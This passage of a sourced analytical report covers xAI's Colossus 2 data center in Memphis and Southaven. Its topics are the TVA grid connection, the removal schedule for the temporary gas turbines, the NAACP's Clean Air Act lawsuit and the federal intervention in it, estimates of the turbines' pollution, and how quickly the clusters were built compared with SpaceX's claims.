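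Dan Pratt of TVA told the newspaper that MZX Tech buys electricity directly from TVA, whereas Colossus 1 buys it from MLGW. xAI builds the site's transmission lines and transformers. It also pays a new data center rate that the board adopted at the same meeting. The *Commercial Appeal* described the rate as a 10 percent increase for data centers above 5 MW. Hardiman added in *TVA hikes electric rates on Memphis data centers* that these customers would pay far more for access to the wider grid. TVA says the purpose is to stop households and factories from subsidizing data center growth.

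Supplying xAI with 950 MW would take almost a quarter of the 4,120 MW of new generating capacity that TVA is building.

TVA has not said whether Colossus 2 must reduce its consumption when the grid is short of power. Its board made this a condition of both approvals for Colossus 1. TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, told LPM (2024) that xAI had committed to install Megapacks and to be able to cut its load at 30 minutes' notice. The later terms for Colossus 1 allow cuts of 50 to 80 percent, each lasting two to four hours, perhaps four or five times a year. Such a commitment helps a utility a lot because it must build enough capacity for the year's highest demand, which may last only 20 to 90 hours.

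xAI seems likely to have a similar duty at Colossus 2. Novaknown reports that the batteries could let the campus leave the grid for four hours when TVA asks. To replace 950 MW for that long, xAI would need 3.8 GWh, more than the 720 Megapacks could store. They could almost cover an 80 percent cut, which would take about 3.0 GWh, and could cover a 50 percent cut, which would take 1.9 GWh. The 1,377 Megapacks of the November count could cover the full 3.8 GWh. xAI could instead run its turbines harder, but that would increase local pollution, probably on hot summer afternoons.

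The grid connection also creates a new danger if the site suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024 a faulty line in Virginia caused data centers with a combined load of 1.5 GW to switch to backup power at once, which left the grid with a sudden surplus. Colossus 2 alone could now cause a drop in demand almost two-thirds as large. Tesla says Megapacks can prevent this by charging from the grid in place of the computers until the site reconnects. The batteries need spare capacity to do that but a full charge to replace grid power for four hours, so xAI has to balance the two.

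### What happens to the turbines

xAI still needs its power plant despite the connection. The July settlement bars xAI from bringing more mobile turbines to Southaven and sets a removal date for each of the 69. The first 11 TM2500s were due to stop in the second half of August, a year after they arrived. At the end of that month, xAI said it had powered down 11 turbines, the Clarke County Tribune reported. The other 58 had an expected output of 1,429 MW.

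That supply left little margin for the 550,000 GPUs Musk counted in September. With cooling, they need about 1.4 to 1.6 GW at full power, depending on what SpaceX's ratings include. The next 220,000 GPUs need around 650 MW more. Unless much of the permanent plant was already running, xAI could not have operated all of these GPUs without the grid. So Musk's word "additional" is probably accurate, in that the new connection mostly feeds new computers.

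Two more TM2500s must stop by December 17, 2026, and all 14 Titan 130s by the end of the year. The remaining 42 turbines, which total about 1,200 MW, must stop one after another from late March to mid-July 2027. SpaceXSI promises in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* to remove every temporary turbine by July 2027 as it brings the permanent plant into service. Supply problems have already delayed some of the 41 permanent turbines, so the state let most of the Titan 130s stay beyond their first year.

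If both sides keep to the schedule, Colossus 2 will have 1,240 MW of permanent turbines and almost a gigawatt from TVA in the summer of 2027. That is about 2.2 GW before any reserve, enough for roughly 770,000 GPUs. The 1.21 million GPUs that Musk planned for the end of 2026 would need around 3.5 GW. The Doosan turbines could supply the difference, but the current air permit does not cover them. Without them or a larger grid connection, xAI will have to leave many of those GPUs idle, install them elsewhere, or ask Mississippi for more time with the temporary turbines.

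## The dispute over the gas turbines

xAI installed its temporary turbines in Southaven without air permits, and a federal court in Mississippi has yet to decide whether it broke the law by doing so. The NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 over the 27 turbines that had arrived by the start of the year. xAI's answer is that Mississippi's environmental regulator had told it in writing that it needed no permit. In October Judge Debra Brown refused to end the case, first at the Justice Department's request and then at xAI's.

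### When a turbine needs a permit

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, treats stationary and mobile sources differently. The owner of a stationary source, such as a power plant, generally needs a permit before building it. Mobile sources include cars, trucks and construction equipment. Their manufacturers must meet federal emission standards, but owners don't need a permit for each place where they use them.

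The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes the rules for stationary sources in Mississippi. Three of them matter here:

- Any new stationary source needs a state construction permit, whatever its size, unless one of 15 exemptions applies. Mobile sources are exempt, but there is no exemption for temporary ones.
- A plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, such as nitrogen oxides, needs a stricter "major source" permit. The applicant has to model the effect on local air, and the public can comment. The plant must then use the best available control technology, which means the largest reduction that the regulator finds achievable after considering cost and energy use.
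- A plant that could emit 10 tons a year of a single toxic pollutant, such as formaldehyde, has to meet a separate set of limits.

The Southaven plant is far above the 250-ton threshold. Most trailer-mounted turbines come with a guarantee that nitrogen oxides will make up no more than 25 parts per million (ppm) of the exhaust. At that level, a 25 MW turbine running all year emits about 100 tons, so three would make a plant a major source. Aerial photographs from October 31, 2025, show 18 turbines on the site. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about whether the exemption for mobile sources applies.

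On July 25, 2025, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about the company's plans. MDEQ replied on July 29, and the first three turbines arrived on August 1. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that MDEQ called the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Officials in Memphis had used similar reasoning at Colossus 1, where a county exemption covered generators that moved within 364 days, as Tom's Hardware reported.

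The 12-month limit resembles a federal rule for portable piston engines, such as diesel generators. These can count as "nonroad engines", a kind of mobile source, if they stay in one place for no more than a year. But in a notice revising its turbine standards, the federal Environmental Protection Agency explained that turbines do not qualify, because the definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to the federal standards for stationary sources (EPA, 2026). Those standards cover all but the smallest turbines, and they apply even to a turbine on a vehicle, unless it propels itself while it operates.

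The size cutoff is a heat input of 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per hour, enough for roughly one megawatt of electricity. The smallest turbines at Southaven produce 13 times as much. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the NAACP, told DeSoto County News that machines that normally qualify as mobile are much smaller, like a backup diesel engine that someone might tow behind a car.

MDEQ's argument that the turbines are temporary has also weakened. In July 2026 the regulator allowed some of them to stay another five months, well past its own 12-month definition of temporary.

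### What EPA changed in 2026

When EPA finalized its new turbine standards on January 9, 2026, it noted that turbines on vehicles "continue to be subject to" the stationary standards, as they had been under the earlier rules. EPA did not create a new permit requirement, although Tom's Hardware reported that the standards closed a loophole by requiring air permits for portable turbines. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a web page from one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, likewise calls the rule an EPA ruling that such turbines need permits. The absence of a new requirement is worse for xAI, because it means that the same law applied when the first turbines arrived in 2025.

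In other ways, EPA made the rules easier for operators. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) describes a new class of temporary turbines, which can stay at one site for up to 24 months. Their nitrogen oxide limit is 25 ppm, compared with 15 ppm for a new permanent turbine of the same size in heavy use, and they need no annual emission tests. If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, it loses its temporary status for the whole period, and the owner can't restart the 24 months by replacing the turbine.

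The Southaven turbines could fit into this class because xAI has to remove all of them by July 2027, less than 24 months after the first ones arrived. That would not solve xAI's legal problem, because the class only determines how clean a turbine must be and how often the owner must test it. A plant above the 250-ton threshold still needs a construction permit. At most, the state can leave temporary emissions out of part of the air quality analysis.

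Before settling on this class, EPA asked for comments on exempting temporary turbines from the stationary standards altogether. It decided against this because there were no mobile-source standards for turbines, so an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Some commenters also worried about companies putting many temporary turbines in one place, which is what xAI did in Southaven.

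EPA wrote a conditional exemption into the rule. If it adopts nonroad standards for portable turbines, turbines that meet them will no longer count as stationary and will not need construction permits. Trinity Consultants told its clients in *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* that the exemption would not be available until EPA adopted those standards. Trinity had handled xAI's correspondence with MDEQ about the Southaven turbines.

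EPA seems interested in going further. On March 31 its air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed that it was considering treating large on-site generators at data centers as mobile sources (Collins and Boudreau, 2026, *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*). In May it also proposed letting developers build the parts of a plant that emit nothing before they have an air permit (Guillén, 2026, *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*). Neither idea would clearly help xAI in court, because the Southaven turbines emit pollution and no manufacturer could have certified them in 2025 to standards that did not exist.

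### The permit for the permanent plant

Mississippi's March 2026 permit covers the permanent plant's 41 turbines but not the temporary ones. It also does not settle the lawsuit, because under the state's rules a later permit does not release an owner from liability for building or running equipment illegally. DeSoto County News described the public response to the permit as a "resounding 'no'".

The permanent plant's pollution will depend mainly on its catalysts. In selective catalytic reduction, the operator injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The 41 turbines would emit about 3,000 tons of nitrogen oxides in a year at full power if they ran at 15 ppm, the federal limit for new turbines of this size in heavy use. They would emit about 1,000 tons at 5 ppm, the limit for the largest turbines,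 which EPA expects to use catalysts. These estimates are based on the federal standards. Mississippi's permit has to require the best available technology, so its limits can be stricter.

The permanent plant could produce more than twice as much electricity as the first 27 turbines and still emit less nitrogen oxide than the NAACP estimates for those turbines.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens and groups sue a polluter in a citizen suit. For most violations they must give 60 days' notice, which gives the government time to act first. A citizen suit cannot go ahead if EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sent their notice on February 13, 2026. Neither EPA nor the state took xAI to court, and the groups sued on April 14, 60 days after the notice.

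The plaintiffs named xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the power plant, as defendants. They asked the court to stop the turbines until the companies had permits, order better pollution controls, and impose civil penalties.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day for each violation. That would be about $45 million a year if a court treated the whole plant as a single violation, or about $1.2 billion a year if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. The actual penalty could be much lower, since judges must consider a company's good faith and the money it saved by not complying. MDEQ's letter helps xAI show good faith, but the months xAI gained by not waiting for a permit count against it when judges consider what it saved.

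On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, the NAACP argued that xAI had added six turbines by the day of the lawsuit. The true number was higher, since the inventory xAI later gave the state lists 37 turbines by April 6, ten more than in the complaint.

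xAI asked Brown in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile and exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf, and that citizen suits of this kind were unconstitutional. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) adds that xAI pointed to the states' "primary responsibility" for carrying out federal air standards. Mississippi supported this view. Miller (2026), in *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement*, reported that the state and the federal government both accused the plaintiffs of undermining "cooperative federalism", the division of work between them.

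### The Justice Department steps in

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward argued that "ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law belongs to the Executive Branch", according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The department based this argument on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the power to carry out the laws. It also claimed that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security.

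*A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis from Harvard Law School's Environmental & Energy Law Program, found that the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. No court had accepted the Justice Department's central argument. The analysis also identified a problem with the department's reading of the Clean Air Act, which blocks a citizen suit when the government is prosecuting the polluter. It is hard to see how that provision could also let the government block a suit when it has chosen not to prosecute.

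The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the Justice Department's theory could extend beyond air pollution to other major environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act.

The department's first motion had a technical flaw because it left out EPA's administrator, to whom the Act gives the right to intervene. In July the department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). By early September the government still had no ruling, and it demanded that Brown either let it into the case or pause the case so that it could appeal (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*).

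On September 18 the government went to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Mississippi. It argued that Brown's delay amounted to a refusal and asked the court to pause the NAACP's lawsuit in the meantime. xAI supported the request in a brief on October 12, telling the court that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) noted that the brief did not name the conflict.

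The Fifth Circuit denied the pause. Brown later called the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026).

### What Judge Brown decided

In her October 19 order, Brown let EPA's administrator join the case but refused to dismiss it. The government had argued that EPA's role in enforcing the Act allowed it to end the suit over the plaintiffs' objection. Brown found that the right to intervene does not include that power. According to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026), she answered that Congress wanted private lawsuits to remain possible if regulators chose, "for whatever reason", not to act.

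Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. The government filed one that day, in the form of a claim against the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government asked Brown to declare that its right to intervene includes a right to dismiss. She had rejected this argument four days earlier, so the government was probably preserving it for another appeal.

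On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) gives her three main conclusions:

- The NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act.
- The turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan.
- Citizen suits do not take power away from the president or unlawfully hand government power to private groups. People who bring them sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

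The conclusion about mobile sources is the most damaging for xAI. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its position but did not consider the court bound by it, Stan reported. Mississippi's air quality plan became enforceable as federal law when EPA approved it, so a federal judge can decide what it means. A state official's letter may reduce the penalty but can't change the plan. Before the ruling, the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a win for the plaintiffs would show other companies that a state agency's approval does not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits.

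Brown has not yet decided whether xAI and MZX Tech are liable, because at this stage she only had to decide whether the claims could proceed. But whether a trailer-mounted turbine is mobile is mostly a question of law, so the evidence at trial is unlikely to change her answer. Unless a higher court disagrees, xAI has lost its main defense. It can still dispute the emission estimates, the number of violations and the penalties.

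*xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court also hadn't decided on an injunction by October 20, more than five months after the NAACP requested it. The longer the court takes, the less an injunction can achieve, because xAI has to remove the temporary turbines by mid-July 2027 anyway. That deadline doesn't affect the penalties, which are for past violations.

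### How much the turbines pollute

In the complaint, the NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. In May it raised its estimates to 837 tons of carbon monoxide, 236 tons of fine particles and 25 tons of formaldehyde. By October the plaintiffs' estimates had reached more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The nitrogen oxide estimate grew roughly in line with the fleet's expected output, which more than tripled between January and July.

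Based on their specifications, the 27 turbines would produce about 2,000 tons a year if they all ran at full power year-round and emitted 25 ppm. But the 14 smallest were supposed to have catalysts. The other 13, which only inject water to cool the flame, would produce about 1,250 tons on their own. With good catalysts on the rest, the total would be around 1,400 tons. The NAACP's figure of 1,700 tons is higher, perhaps because voluntary pollution controls generally don't count under the law when calculating what a plant could emit. Both totals are more than five times the threshold for a major source.

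Actual emissions were lower, at least at first. Thermal images submitted by the plaintiffs show at least nine of 18 turbines running on October 31, 2025, and Floodlight's images from late January 2026 show 15 of 27. If the plant ran at about half its capacity, it would have emitted roughly 700 to 850 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By June the site needed most of the plant's output to run all its GPUs, so emissions were probably much closer to the maximum.

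In its complaint, the NAACP calls the plant "likely" the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, and elsewhere "one of the largest". The second description is safer because the first depends on the plant running at full power.

### What is known about the harm

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which can trigger asthma attacks. Fine particles increase the risk of heart attacks and early death. Formaldehyde can cause cancer. Scientists have established these effects for the pollutants in general. It is much harder to say how much pollution the turbines have added to the air people breathe in Southaven, because that depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to the nearest homes.

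Some of those homes are half a mile away. An elementary school is about a mile from the plant, and Jones counts six public schools within two miles. Tens of thousands of people live nearby.

The area's air was already poor before the turbines arrived. The NAACP's complaint cites several years of monitoring data with ozone above the federal standard in both Memphis and DeSoto County, where the plant is. The number of high-ozone days in the county has risen since 2019. These readings show that the area had little room for another large source of nitrogen oxides, but most predate the first turbine, so they can't show the turbines' effect. Officially, DeSoto County still meets the federal standards, which is why the plant falls under the permit program for areas with clean air.

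Researchers could measure the plant's own effect by comparing readings from monitors upwind and downwind of it, before and after xAI started the turbines. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Southaven. A major source permit would have required a computer model of how the pollution spreads, which would have provided some of the missing evidence. xAI and MDEQ skipped this step by treating the turbines as exempt.

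The evidence on noise comes mainly from residents. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, can hear them indoors and wears earplugs to sleep. According to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*, other residents have filed a proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX over the noise, which they say lowers the value of their homes. The noise is easier to trace to the plant than an illness is, since people can hear where the sound comes from. But the permit rules in the NAACP's case concern air pollution, so the noise can't prove a violation of them.

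Several members also said they had changed how they live. A couple about five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives over less often, because one of them has been hospitalized with breathing problems and a parent has asthma. Legally, these accounts help establish that the members have a personal stake in the case, but they don't show that the turbines made anyone ill.

### Jobs, taxes and the military

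Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has promoted the Southaven project as an investment of more than $20 billion. This number is a poor measure of the local benefit, since most of the cost of an AI data center is chips and other equipment made elsewhere. Southaven gains mainly from construction work, permanent jobs and whatever property tax xAI pays under its agreement with the city. Residents near the plant bear most of the noise and pollution, while the tax revenue is shared across the city and county.

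The company and the state also dispute that the plant is as dirty as its opponents claim. xAI's consultants told MDEQ in November 2025 that all the Solar turbines then on site had catalysts and that the TM2500s used water injection. MDEQ maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules. The NAACP replies that the larger turbines have no catalysts, and that MDEQ would have had to consider requiring them before issuing a permit. The NAACP has the better argument. Voluntary controls reduce pollution, but without a permit nobody outside the company decides whether they are good enough, and the public has no chance to object.

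The federal government's case is based on the military's use of Grok. A defense official told the court that a government version of the model "provides critical support" to US forces, who had used it in recent attacks on Iran, Route Fifty reported. He argued that the military would suffer if xAI could not keep improving the model.

This mattered little for Brown's October rulings, which were about who has the power to bring or end a lawsuit. It matters more for the injunction, because a judge has to consider the public interest before ordering a shutdown. Running Grok for the military probably takes only a small part of xAI's computing capacity and could move to another data center. Training better versions takes far more capacity, but xAI was renting about 95,000 of Colossus 2's GPUs to Anthropic, so it could have lost a good deal of power before having to cut back its own training.

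The new grid connection weakens the argument further. When the NAACP asked for the injunction in May, the turbines were the site's only large source of electricity, and stopping them would have shut down nearly everything. Musk says TVA now supplies almost a gigawatt, which would be enough to run about 330,000 GPUs with cooling. If so, an injunction would still be expensive for xAI but would no longer shut down Colossus 2.

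## How fast the clusters were built

According to SpaceX's registration statement, the first cluster at Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, the first at Colossus 2 took 91 days and the second there took 64 days.

| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Build time | Power added per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | about 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 122 days | 1.1 MW |
| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 GB200s | 210 MW | 91 days | 2.3 MW |
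| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days | 3.4 MW |

By these figures, xAI tripled the number of megawatts it added per day, partly because a GB300 draws about 50% more power than an H100. The number of GPUs it added per day roughly doubled, from about 820 to 1,720.

SpaceX does not say when any of the three counts started or stopped. Satellite images and Mississippi's turbine inventory narrow the dates and suggest the counts cover different amounts of work.

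### When each count began

The 122-day figure is the easiest to check. On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought the cluster online that weekend, and that it had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). That puts the start in the first days of May. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site, 131 days before Musk's post. The 122 days therefore cover nearly all of the building work. Hetzner wrote that xAI had chosen the site only in June, but that is more likely when the project became public.

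SpaceX's 91-day count must have started months after xAI bought the Colossus 2 warehouse on March 7, 2025. If it had started with the purchase, it would have ended on June 6, eight weeks before the first turbine reached Southaven. Epoch AI saw in a satellite image from September 8 that the turbines were not yet fully connected, and by October 19 they appeared to be. If the cluster came online between those two dates, the count began between June 9 and July 20 and left out at least the first three months of work. Ontiveros and colleagues mention a post by Musk that showed racks already installed in July, so the count may have started when the racks arrived.

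SpaceX says xAI brought the second cluster online in 64 days "following the initial cluster", but it is hard to tell when those 64 days began. The most natural reading is that they began once the first cluster was running, which would put the second one online no later than December 22, 2025. But the satellite and thermal images from January suggest that only one cluster was running, and the site barely had enough turbines for two until more arrived in late March.

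If the second cluster had to wait for the new turbines and was running by April 6, the 64 days began between January 19 and February 1, just after Musk announced that the whole gigawatt was operational. Alternatively, xAI may have switched the second cluster on by late December but not yet been able to run it at full power. Both readings are possible because SpaceX doesn't define "online".

### Longer clocks

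Using the same kind of start and end date for every stage changes the results. The end dates for Colossus 2 are the dates of satellite images, so each stage may have finished somewhat earlier.

| Stage | Start | Running by | Days | Power added per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 131 | 1.0 MW |
| Colossus 1, next 100,000 | September 2, 2024 | February 17, 2025 | 168 | 0.8 MW |
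| Colossus 2, first 110,000 | March 7, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 226 | 0.9 MW |
| Colossus 2, second 110,000 | October 19, 2025 | April 6, 2026 | 169 | 1.3 MW |
| Colossus 2, next 220,000 | April 6, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 70 | at least 5.7 MW |

On this count, the first cluster at Colossus 2 took longer than the first at Colossus 1. SpaceX's statement that xAI built the Colossus 2 cluster "even faster" is true only if the count begins at the later start date. It was a bigger job, though, with 60 percent more power and a generating site in another state. The last row probably overstates the pace, because xAI seems to have installed many of those GPUs before April 6.

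The time Colossus 2 took to reach a gigawatt depends on whether facility power or IT power is measured. Facility power probably passed a gigawatt in the second half of May 2026, a little over 14 months after the purchase. IT power passed a gigawatt between mid-June and late September, 15 to 18 months after the purchase. The time would have been ten months if the whole gigawatt had been running when Musk announced it.

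SpaceX's quarterly nameplate figures avoid the problem of choosing a start date. Fortune (2026) gives 400 MW for the end of June 2025 and 1.4 GW for a year later, and SpaceX later reported 1.7 GW for the end of September 2026. Capacity therefore grew by 1,300 MW in 457 days, an average of 2.8 MW per day. These figures cover all of the company's data centers and include GPUs that aren't running yet. The average is between the 2.3 and 3.4 MW per day in SpaceX's short counts. Those counts overstate how fast each cluster was built, but they describe the overall pace fairly well because xAI works on several clusters at once.

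### Against other builders

Epoch AI compares large US sites, including ones built for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, by three dates: the first visible construction, the first sign of operation, and the date facility power reaches a gigawatt. For Colossus 2, it saw land clearing on February 28, 2025, a week before the purchase date that Ontiveros and colleagues give. By these definitions, the site took at most 233 days to start operating and at most 472 days to reach a gigawatt.

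All these dates are approximate. High-resolution images are sporadic, so Epoch AI warns that a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time an image shows that it has passed 1 GW. Colossus 2, for example, had 1.23 GW of facility power in the June image. Companies also define "operational" differently, some as when a site first draws power and others as when its first cluster is online.

Epoch AI has to estimate when many sites began operating. It assumes 150 days from the completion of the roof, the typical time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. xAI's first two buildings already had roofs, so its times can be compared with this estimate. Its 91 and 64 days are well under 150, even though they cover full clusters and Epoch AI's estimate runs only to the first sign of operation. Counted from the purchase of the warehouse, however, xAI took between 185 and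 226 days. It still had to install cooling and a power supply, and Epoch AI allows more than 150 days when a finished building lacks them.

Ontiveros and colleagues made a more direct comparison in September 2025, writing that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. They presumably meant Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Crusoe built for the other two companies. Their six months run from March 7 to August 22, when they counted enough chillers for 200 MW. Most of the GPUs could not have been running then, since the turbines were still arriving. The analysts note that a data center is ready some time before its GPUs are. With October 19 as the end date, xAI took up to seven and a half months. If the 15 months ended with running GPUs, xAI was about twice as fast, not two and a half times.

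SpaceX's own comparison is the least fair. It compares the 122 and 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years to build a 100 MW data center on an empty site. By that measure, xAI built the first Colossus 2 cluster eight times as fast. The figure falls to a little over three times if the count starts when the warehouse was purchased, and the benchmark still includes constructing a building, which xAI did not have to do.

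Recent construction gives some evidence of how quickly the company can build from scratch. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the construction time of Minihard, a new building at Colossus 2, at about five months, and expected about four for Gun Range, on a newly bought plot just south of the state line. Even if filling Minihard with its planned 440 MW of GPUs took another five months, the total would be well under half the benchmark, for a site with more than four times the power. The analysts think SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world, ahead even of its Chinese competitors. They calculate that Colossus 2 is adding 2 GW, nearly twice the capacity of Stargate Abilene, in just under a year.

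### Where the speed came from

SpaceX attributes the speed to first-principles thinking, its own generators and batteries, liquid cooling, dense racks and efficient networks. measuredai lists existing buildings, on-site power and leased equipment. One can also add early access to chips and a willingness to start each stage before the previous one finished.

**On-site power** probably saved the most time. The grid connection that Focal News reported on December 1, 2026, came almost 21 months after the warehouse purchase. If xAI had waited for it, the first cluster would have taken nearly as long as SpaceX's two-year benchmark, even with a building ready on the first day.

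Renting turbines was quicker than ordering new ones, but xAI has to pay first for the temporary units and then for the permanent power plant.

Putting the turbines in Mississippi saved the months that an air permit would have taken, but it led to the NAACP's lawsuit. Besides a fine, xAI risked a court order to stop the turbines, which in early 2026 would have shut down the entire site.

**Existing buildings** saved less time. If xAI can put up Minihard in about five months, reusing the warehouse is unlikely to have saved much more than that, although iXBT describes Minihard as much smaller than the earlier buildings. Reuse also limited the layout. Ontiveros and colleagues considered ways xAI could fit more than a gigawatt at the site, including adding a second floor to the warehouse, arranging the racks unusually and buying more land. xAI bought more land and buildings and has since moved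 on to new construction.

**Early access to chips** mattered at both sites. Hetzner reports that for Colossus 1, xAI took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. That gave xAI a head start at the expense of Tesla, a public company with shareholders besides Elon Musk. Ontiveros and colleagues report that by September 2025, Nvidia had allocated the GPUs for Colossus 2, but xAI still had to raise the money to pay for them.

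Chips that arrive early can also sit idle. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first block of 110,000 GPUs at $9.1 billion, including the building. Over an assumed five-year life, that is about $150 million for each month the block is idle. The nameplate figures suggest that more than one block was idle in March 2026.

**Overlapping stages** saves time in the same way and carries a similar risk. In 2025, workers were installing racks before the turbines had arrived, and SpaceX now often starts building before it has found a power supply. If the power comes late, the company has a finished building full of GPUs it cannot run.

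The project has caused problems for people nearby. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site, both to deal with complaints about noise and to house construction workers. xAI also put off the water recycling plant it had promised Memphis.

Building quickly does not seem to have raised construction costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Earlier operation is also valuable. At the price Anthropic pays ($1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs), a block of 110,000 would bring in about $420 million a month. This is nearly three times the monthly cost of leaving the block idle, so on these figures xAI is better off ordering too early than too late.

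### Promised and actual dates

Most of Musk's dates for Colossus 2 have slipped by a few months. The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Promise | Date promised | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt in operation | January 17, 2026 | Facility power passed a gigawatt around late May | About four months late |
| 1.5 GW | April 2026 | Enough GPUs by September or October | Several months late |
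| 550,000 GPUs | None given | In place by September 24, according to Musk | Met |
| MACROHARDRR in operation | February 2026 | Probably running by mid-June | Late |
| 220,000 more GPUs | Around October 1, 2026 | Probably more than half installed by September 30 | Unresolved |
| 220,000 more GPUs | November 2026 | No figures yet | Unresolved |
| 220,000 more GPUs | Late December 2026 | Not yet due | Unresolved |
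| Gun Range and Spam | End of 2026 | Gun Range under construction in early November | Unresolved |

No measure shows Colossus 2 reaching 1.5 GW in April. On April 6 the site had about 640 MW of facility power. The 550,000 GPUs that Musk counted in September need between 1.4 and 1.6 GW with cooling, so they may have been enough to reach 1.5 GW. If capacity is measured by the GPUs' rated power instead, the site also needed most of the next 220,000 GPUs, which points to October at the earliest.

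The temporary turbines that remained after August could generate slightly less than 1.5 GW. Unless part of the permanent plant was already working, the site could not have drawn that much until TVA's power arrived at the end of November.

By Musk's count, the cluster reached 550,000 GPUs 14 months after he announced the plan. He had set no deadline for the full number, so it cannot be called late. *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, gives 550,000 to 555,000, but it adds little support because the blog also repeats the January claim of a gigawatt as fact.

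MACROHARDRR, the Southaven building that the governor expected to open in February, is probably the one Epoch AI calls Building 2. In April, xAI was only starting to build a large array of coolers there. Some GPUs, cooled by other equipment, may have been running in the building by then, but most must have come later.

Outside forecasts have been both too early and too late. Epoch AI first expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, about three months too early. In August it still projected that Building 3 would be finished in late February 2027. That building is almost certainly Minihard, which had half a roof in mid-June. If it took about five months to build, it would have been complete by the autumn.

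Gun Range could miss its year-end target even if it is built in the four months the analysts expect. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that no data hall had gone up at the newest sites as of September 14, and four months from then is mid-January. ServerNews reported a year-end target for Spam too. If the November and December batches of GPUs are meant for these two buildings, those GPUs may also be late.

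The company's targets for all its data centers together are easier to test. On the August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) expected to end the year with more than 2 GW of compute. Reaching 2 GW from the 1.7 GW it had at the end of September requires adding a little over 3 MW per day, about the same pace as in the third quarter, so the company will probably meet this target. The later forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW requires between 9 and 14 MW per day for three months, compared with an average of 4.4 MW per day in the best quarter so far, the second of 2026.

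## Whether Colossus 2 was the first

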